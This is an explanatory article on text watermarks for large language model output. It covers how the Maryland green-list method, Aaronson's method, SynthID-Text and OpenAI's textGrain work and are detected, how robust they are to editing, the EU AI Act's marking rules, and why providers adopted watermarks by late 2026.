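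In the simplest version, the model may never write a red token. This is a problem when the red list forbids an almost certain word, such as "Obama" after "Barack", the example given in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. The fuller version therefore favours green tokens without forbidding red ones. It adds a constant δ to each green token's logit, the raw score from which the model computes a probability. This multiplies the token's weight by e^δ, or about 7.4 if δ is 2, and the software then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1.

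Suppose the model gives "quick" and "fast" a 50% chance each, and only "quick" is green. The watermark raises the chance of "quick" to 7.4 / (7.4 + 1), or 88%. If "Obama" has a 99.9% chance and is red, while every alternative is green, its chance falls only to 99.3%. The watermark therefore hardly affects near-certain words, but it is also hard to detect in a text made up of them.

The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model. It counts the green tokens and computes

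z = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T* · γ · (1 − γ))

where *T* is the number of tokens, *G* is the number of green ones and γ is the green list's share of the vocabulary. If the green list holds a quarter of the vocabulary, a person who knows nothing about the lists will use about 50 green tokens in a text of 200. If the detector finds 80, the score is

z = (80 − 50) / √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 30 / 6.12 ≈ 4.9

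Chance alone would produce a score this high about once in two million texts. The Maryland researchers used a threshold of 4, which corresponds to about three false alarms in 100,000 texts. Repetition can distort these odds, because the same green token is counted again each time a person reuses a phrase. To correct for this, the researchers count each repeated phrase only once.

They tested the method on about 500 news-style texts of 200 tokens, written by a small open model. With half the vocabulary green and δ set to 2, the detector caught 98.4% of them. Most of the texts it missed had little variety in their word choices, typically because the model was reproducing text from its training data.

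### Methods that keep the model's own probabilities

A green list pushes the model towards some words, if only slightly. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, had already proposed a way to avoid this in 2022, while on leave at OpenAI. The key and the preceding tokens give every candidate for the next token a number *r* between 0 and 1. If the model gives a candidate the probability *p*, the software picks the one with the largest value of

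*r*^(1/*p*)

Suppose "grey" has a probability of 0.6 and "cloudy" 0.4, and the key assigns them the numbers 0.3 and 0.7. The resulting values are about 0.13 and 0.41, so the software writes "cloudy". Over many different contexts, the software still picks each word exactly as often as the model's probabilities specify. The detector recomputes the numbers and checks whether the words in a text have unusually high ones.

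With this method, the key determines every choice. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) point out in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* that the same prompt therefore tends to produce the same answer each time. A user who asked for a second version of a poem could get the first one again, and a hallucination detector that compares several sampled answers would have no differences to compare.

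Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text keeps more randomness in the choice of each token. The software draws several candidates according to the model's probabilities and runs a knockout tournament between them, using scores derived from the key to decide which ones advance. If a context has already occurred in the text, the software draws the next token without a watermark to avoid repeating the same preference.

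Google began using SynthID-Text in Gemini in 2024 and published the method in *Nature* that October. According to Anthropic, Google had tested the watermark on part of Gemini's traffic, and users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant change. This is good evidence that the watermark doesn't make answers noticeably worse. It doesn't show whether people mind being detectable, because users were rating only the answers.

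### Why OpenAI held back

According to an August 2024 *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*, OpenAI staff had been arguing for roughly two years about a watermark for ChatGPT's text, and it had been ready for about a year. "It's just a matter of pressing a button," one person told the newspaper. According to internal documents, the watermark was 99.9% accurate when ChatGPT had written enough text.

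In April 2023, OpenAI surveyed ChatGPT users, and nearly 30% said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival's product didn't. In another survey that month, people around the world supported a tool for detecting AI text by four to one. These results are compatible because a student who uses ChatGPT to write essays has a reason to avoid a watermark, while the teacher who would benefit from one may not be a customer.

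Survey answers can differ from behavior, and one result can't prove why a company made a decision. OpenAI gave other reasons in public. Someone could defeat the watermark by translating the text or having another model reword it. BTW Media's *OpenAI’s text watermarking method for detecting AI-generated text* also describes the company's concern that watermarking could affect non-native English speakers more than others. They may use ChatGPT to correct or polish their own work, and a detector could stigmatize that use. OpenAI added that even a low false-positive rate would produce many false alarms if people checked large volumes of text.

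In January 2023, OpenAI released a classifier that tried to recognise AI-written text from its style, without a watermark. In OpenAI's own tests, it caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. The failure was a reason to be careful about releasing another detector, but it isn't evidence against watermarks, which don't depend on a model having a recognisable style.

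### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format so that others can detect that it is artificial. The marking must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Tools that only help with standard editing are exempt.

The Act entered into force in August 2024, the same month as the *Journal*'s report, but this duty applied only from 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December. A company that doesn't comply risks a fine of €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there’s a catch*.

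The Act doesn't mention green lists or tournaments. A voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, fills in some of the detail and gives companies a way to show that they comply. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. Search Engine Journal (2026) reports that the code doesn't require a watermark on free-form text shorter than 200 tokens (roughly 150 words). Most emails and social media posts could therefore go unmarked.

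The code also requires signatories to let certain outsiders check for the marks, but it doesn't specify how often a detector must be right. In *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules*, Desmarais quotes Thomas Souverain, an AI ethics researcher in Paris, who thinks it's too early to judge whether OpenAI's method is good enough, partly because the Act sets no measurable threshold.

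### What providers had switched on by December 2026

In August, Anthropic became the first of the two companies without a text watermark to announce one. The watermark covers all new Claude models in every country, and customers can't turn it off. Anthropic says it applies the watermark outside the EU because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it by region. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that Anthropic disclosed the change in a help-page update instead of a product announcement, and takes this as a sign that the company regards the watermark as a compliance measure rather than a new feature.

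Older models followed during the autumn. Desyatirikov records that Anthropic listed Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 as unmarked on 23 September and as marked by 8 November. By then, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 14 models with text watermarks both in the company's own products and through its cloud partners, although work on Amazon's service was not due to finish until 10 November. One of the 14, Sonnet 4.6, may not carry the watermark reliably if the customer changes the settings for how randomly it picks words.

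OpenAI took a narrower approach. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (5 October 2026) announced a watermark called textGrain. The company said it would add the watermark to eligible text from ChatGPT and Codex, its coding assistant, "over the coming weeks", but only in the EU. API customers anywhere can choose to turn it on for some models.

| Service | Method | Where it applies | State in early December 2026 |
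|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | SynthID-Text | No regional limit announced | In use since 2024 |
| Claude apps and API | Anthropic's version of SynthID-Text | Worldwide, always on | Live on new models since August and on most older ones since November |
| OpenAI's API | textGrain | Worldwide, if the customer turns it on | Available for some models since 5 October |
| ChatGPT and Codex | textGrain | EU only | Announced on 5 October, completion unconfirmed |

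The last row is uncertain because OpenAI gave no completion date. On 6 November, TIMEWELL (2026) could not confirm that the watermark had reached individual users. The legal deadline has since passed, but that doesn't prove OpenAI met it, and ordinary users have no detector to check with.

Outsiders can learn a little about a watermark without its key. Desyatirikov asked Claude models to write a long number and then choose one of four fruits. On a model that Anthropic listed as marked, changing only the number's last digit shifted the chance of a given fruit by up to 57 percentage points. On two models that were then unmarked, the largest shifts were 7 and 12 points. After Anthropic marked those two as well, one of them showed a shift as large as the first model's. The timing is good evidence of a watermark, but a large shift alone does not prove that a model is watermarked, because an open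 model with no watermark reached 59 points in a similar test.

### How well OpenAI's watermark works

In textGrain, the company limits how much the key may influence the model's choices. Xiang Li, the first author of OpenAI's technical report, explained the idea to 樊 (2026) in the *China Science Daily* article *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. Suppose the model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of all possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, each word still has a 50% chance.

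For any one key, however, the model's word choice is less random. An even choice between two words has an entropy of 0.69, and a 70–30 choice has an entropy of 0.61, so the key removes about 12% of the entropy. Aaronson's method would remove all of it. A developer who uses textGrain can set the percentage, and a higher setting strengthens the signal but makes answers less varied.

OpenAI tested the detector on answers to questions from an internet forum, with the threshold set to flag 1% of unmarked passages. For subjects such as psychology, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages. Rates were much lower for mathematics and recipes, which allow less choice of words. OpenAI reports that textGrain matched or outperformed the other methods it tried, including SynthID-Text, and that the watermark had little or no effect on the model's benchmark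 scores.

Editing does more damage than passage length. In another test with 400 tokens, the detector caught about 92% of unedited passages. When OpenAI replaced 10% of the words with synonyms, the rate fell to 66%, and with 25% replaced it fell to 17%. Each replacement removes more than one word's worth of evidence because the key works together with the preceding tokens. Suppose it uses four of them, as in the version of SynthID-Text that Desyatirikov ran on an open model. A position then keeps its signal only if all five tokens are unchanged, and the share of positions that survive is

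0.9⁵ ≈ 59% with a tenth of the tokens replaced
0.75⁵ ≈ 24% with a quarter replaced

A person who rewrites an answer in their own words will therefore usually remove the watermark without trying to.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, both at the University of Pennsylvania, proved that textGrain is also harder to detect after heavy editing than Aaronson's method. They considered a text of *n* tokens in which a fraction *n*^(−*p*) of the positions keep their signal. The model's uncertainty at each position, meaning the chance that it doesn't write its favourite word, is *n*^(−*q*). As texts get longer, a detector can succeed under these conditions:

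| Watermark | Detectable if |
|---|---|
| Aaronson's method | 2*p* + *q* < 1 |
| textGrain, in its basic form | *p* + *q* < 1/2 |

In a text of 10,000 tokens with *p* and *q* both equal to 0.3, about 6% of the positions keep their signal, and at each one the model is about 94% sure of its next word. The sum for Aaronson's method is 0.9, below its limit of 1, while the sum for textGrain is 0.6, above its limit of one half. The result describes what happens as texts grow without limit, so it can't predict the exact error rate for a student's essay, but it does show that textGrain's design makes some text harder to detect. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also constructed a simple watermark that preserves just as much of the model's freedom and remains detectable in a case where textGrain doesn't, so this weakness is avoidable.

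### Objections from users, and who gets the detector

Some customers dislike watermarking regardless of its error rates. TechRadar's *ChatGPT will soon start secretly watermarking its answers* calls it "deplorable" for an algorithm to influence the wording of a paid service. The software picks at random among plausible words with or without a watermark, although the complaint assumes that it would otherwise have written the best possible word. The tests by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI found no loss of quality. All three companies have an interest in that result, although Google published its method for others to examine.

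It's harder to answer the objection that a watermark reveals too little about who wrote a text. If someone writes an article in Polish and has Claude translate it, the English version carries a watermark because Claude chose every word. Proofreading usually adds too few of the model's own words for the detector to find a watermark, but heavy editing may add enough. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) lists this among the limitations Anthropic has pointed out. People who write in a second language are among the most likely to use a model for translation and heavy editing, so OpenAI's worry from 2024 still applies.

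Both companies have dealt with this mainly by not making their detectors public. Anthropic offers its detector privately to groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, and to businesses that need to check their own output. OpenAI limits its detector to researchers and expert organisations it has approved. OpenAI's detector reports only whether a text carries the watermark, and doesn't identify the user or reveal the conversation.

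With a 1% false-positive rate, a university that checked 20,000 essays written without AI would wrongly flag about 200, so there is a sound case for restricting access. But the restriction also means that most readers of a watermarked text can't learn anything from the watermark. TechRadar's writer questions the purpose of the exercise and concludes that it looks like box-ticking.

Independent testing of OpenAI's detector had barely begun by November. Desmarais reports that John Thickstun of Cornell University and a team at the Kempelen Institute in Bratislava had only just received access. The Slovak researchers plan to test it on different subjects, languages and text lengths. Li told 樊's newspaper that settings tuned for English need adjusting for Chinese, so performance in the EU's 24 official languages is an open question.

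### Whether the law made the difference

The timing strongly suggests that the companies adopted watermarks because of the law. Anthropic could have used SynthID-Text from October 2024, when Google released the code, but started only when the legal duty began to apply. Both companies cite the EU rules as their reason. Where OpenAI used its watermark is stronger evidence than either statement. Once textGrain was ready, OpenAI could have turned it on for every ChatGPT user in the world at almost no extra cost, but it did so by default only where the law required it.

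All the reasons OpenAI gave in 2024 still applied by then. Replacing words with synonyms still defeats the detector, false alarms accumulate, and writers who rely on a model for translation risk suspicion.

The accuracy figures give no sign that a technical breakthrough suddenly made watermarking practical. The accuracy OpenAI now reports is no higher than what it could have had earlier. The Maryland method caught 98.4% of 200-token texts in 2023 with a far stricter limit on false alarms, compared with about 80% for textGrain. However, the two tests used different models and different kinds of text, and the word choices of today's models are probably more predictable, which leaves less room for any watermark. Compared with Aaronson's original method, textGrain does let a provider keep more variety in the model's answers, which could matter to a company whose users often ask for a second attempt.

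Competition is a more serious alternative explanation. The 2023 survey was about what users would do if ChatGPT had a watermark and a rival didn't. A company that fears losing those users has good reason to wait until its rivals add watermarks too. By October 2026, Google and Anthropic were both marking text, so OpenAI had less to lose. However, Anthropic started because of the law, which bound every provider in the EU at once. Much of the law's effect may have come from removing the advantage of holding out, and less of it from the threat of fines.

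Google is the main exception. It marked Gemini's text two years before the law required it, perhaps because it had invented the method and could promote it as a standard. OpenAI voluntarily marked images made with ChatGPT, first with signed labels and later also with Google's SynthID. For text, however, OpenAI had a survey suggesting that marking would lose it customers. The law made marking text worthwhile for the company despite that risk.

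The companies did not install a university group's software to meet this new demand. Anthropic adapted a competitor's method. OpenAI's report on textGrain has nine authors, according to the reference list of *TextSeal2* (2026). At least two of them, Li and the biostatistician Qi Long, work at the University of Pennsylvania. A third, Weijie Su, is a professor at the university's Wharton School, and *China Science Daily* describes him as an OpenAI researcher. These three had published a statistical theory of watermark detection together before the report appeared.

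This makes textGrain one of the clearest examples of academic work reaching a major hosted service. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee describe it as combining the Maryland group's random element with the unbiased choices of Aaronson's method. It also builds on *Debiasing Watermarks for Large Language Models via Maximal Coupling* (2024), an earlier attempt to keep a green list from distorting the model's probabilities. Published papers alone didn't bring it into ChatGPT. Researchers who knew the subject also worked with the company, which had a deadline at the time.

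The law may do less for later researchers. It sets no minimum detection rate, so a provider with an adequate watermark has little legal reason to replace it with a better one. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee have already designed a detector for textGrain that, in theory, finds the watermark in some edited texts where OpenAI's published test fails. OpenAI could install it without changing the model or the way ChatGPT writes, since detection happens afterwards. The company plans to release textGrain as open source, which would let the two researchers try their method on the real system, but Article 50 doesn't require OpenAI to use their detector.
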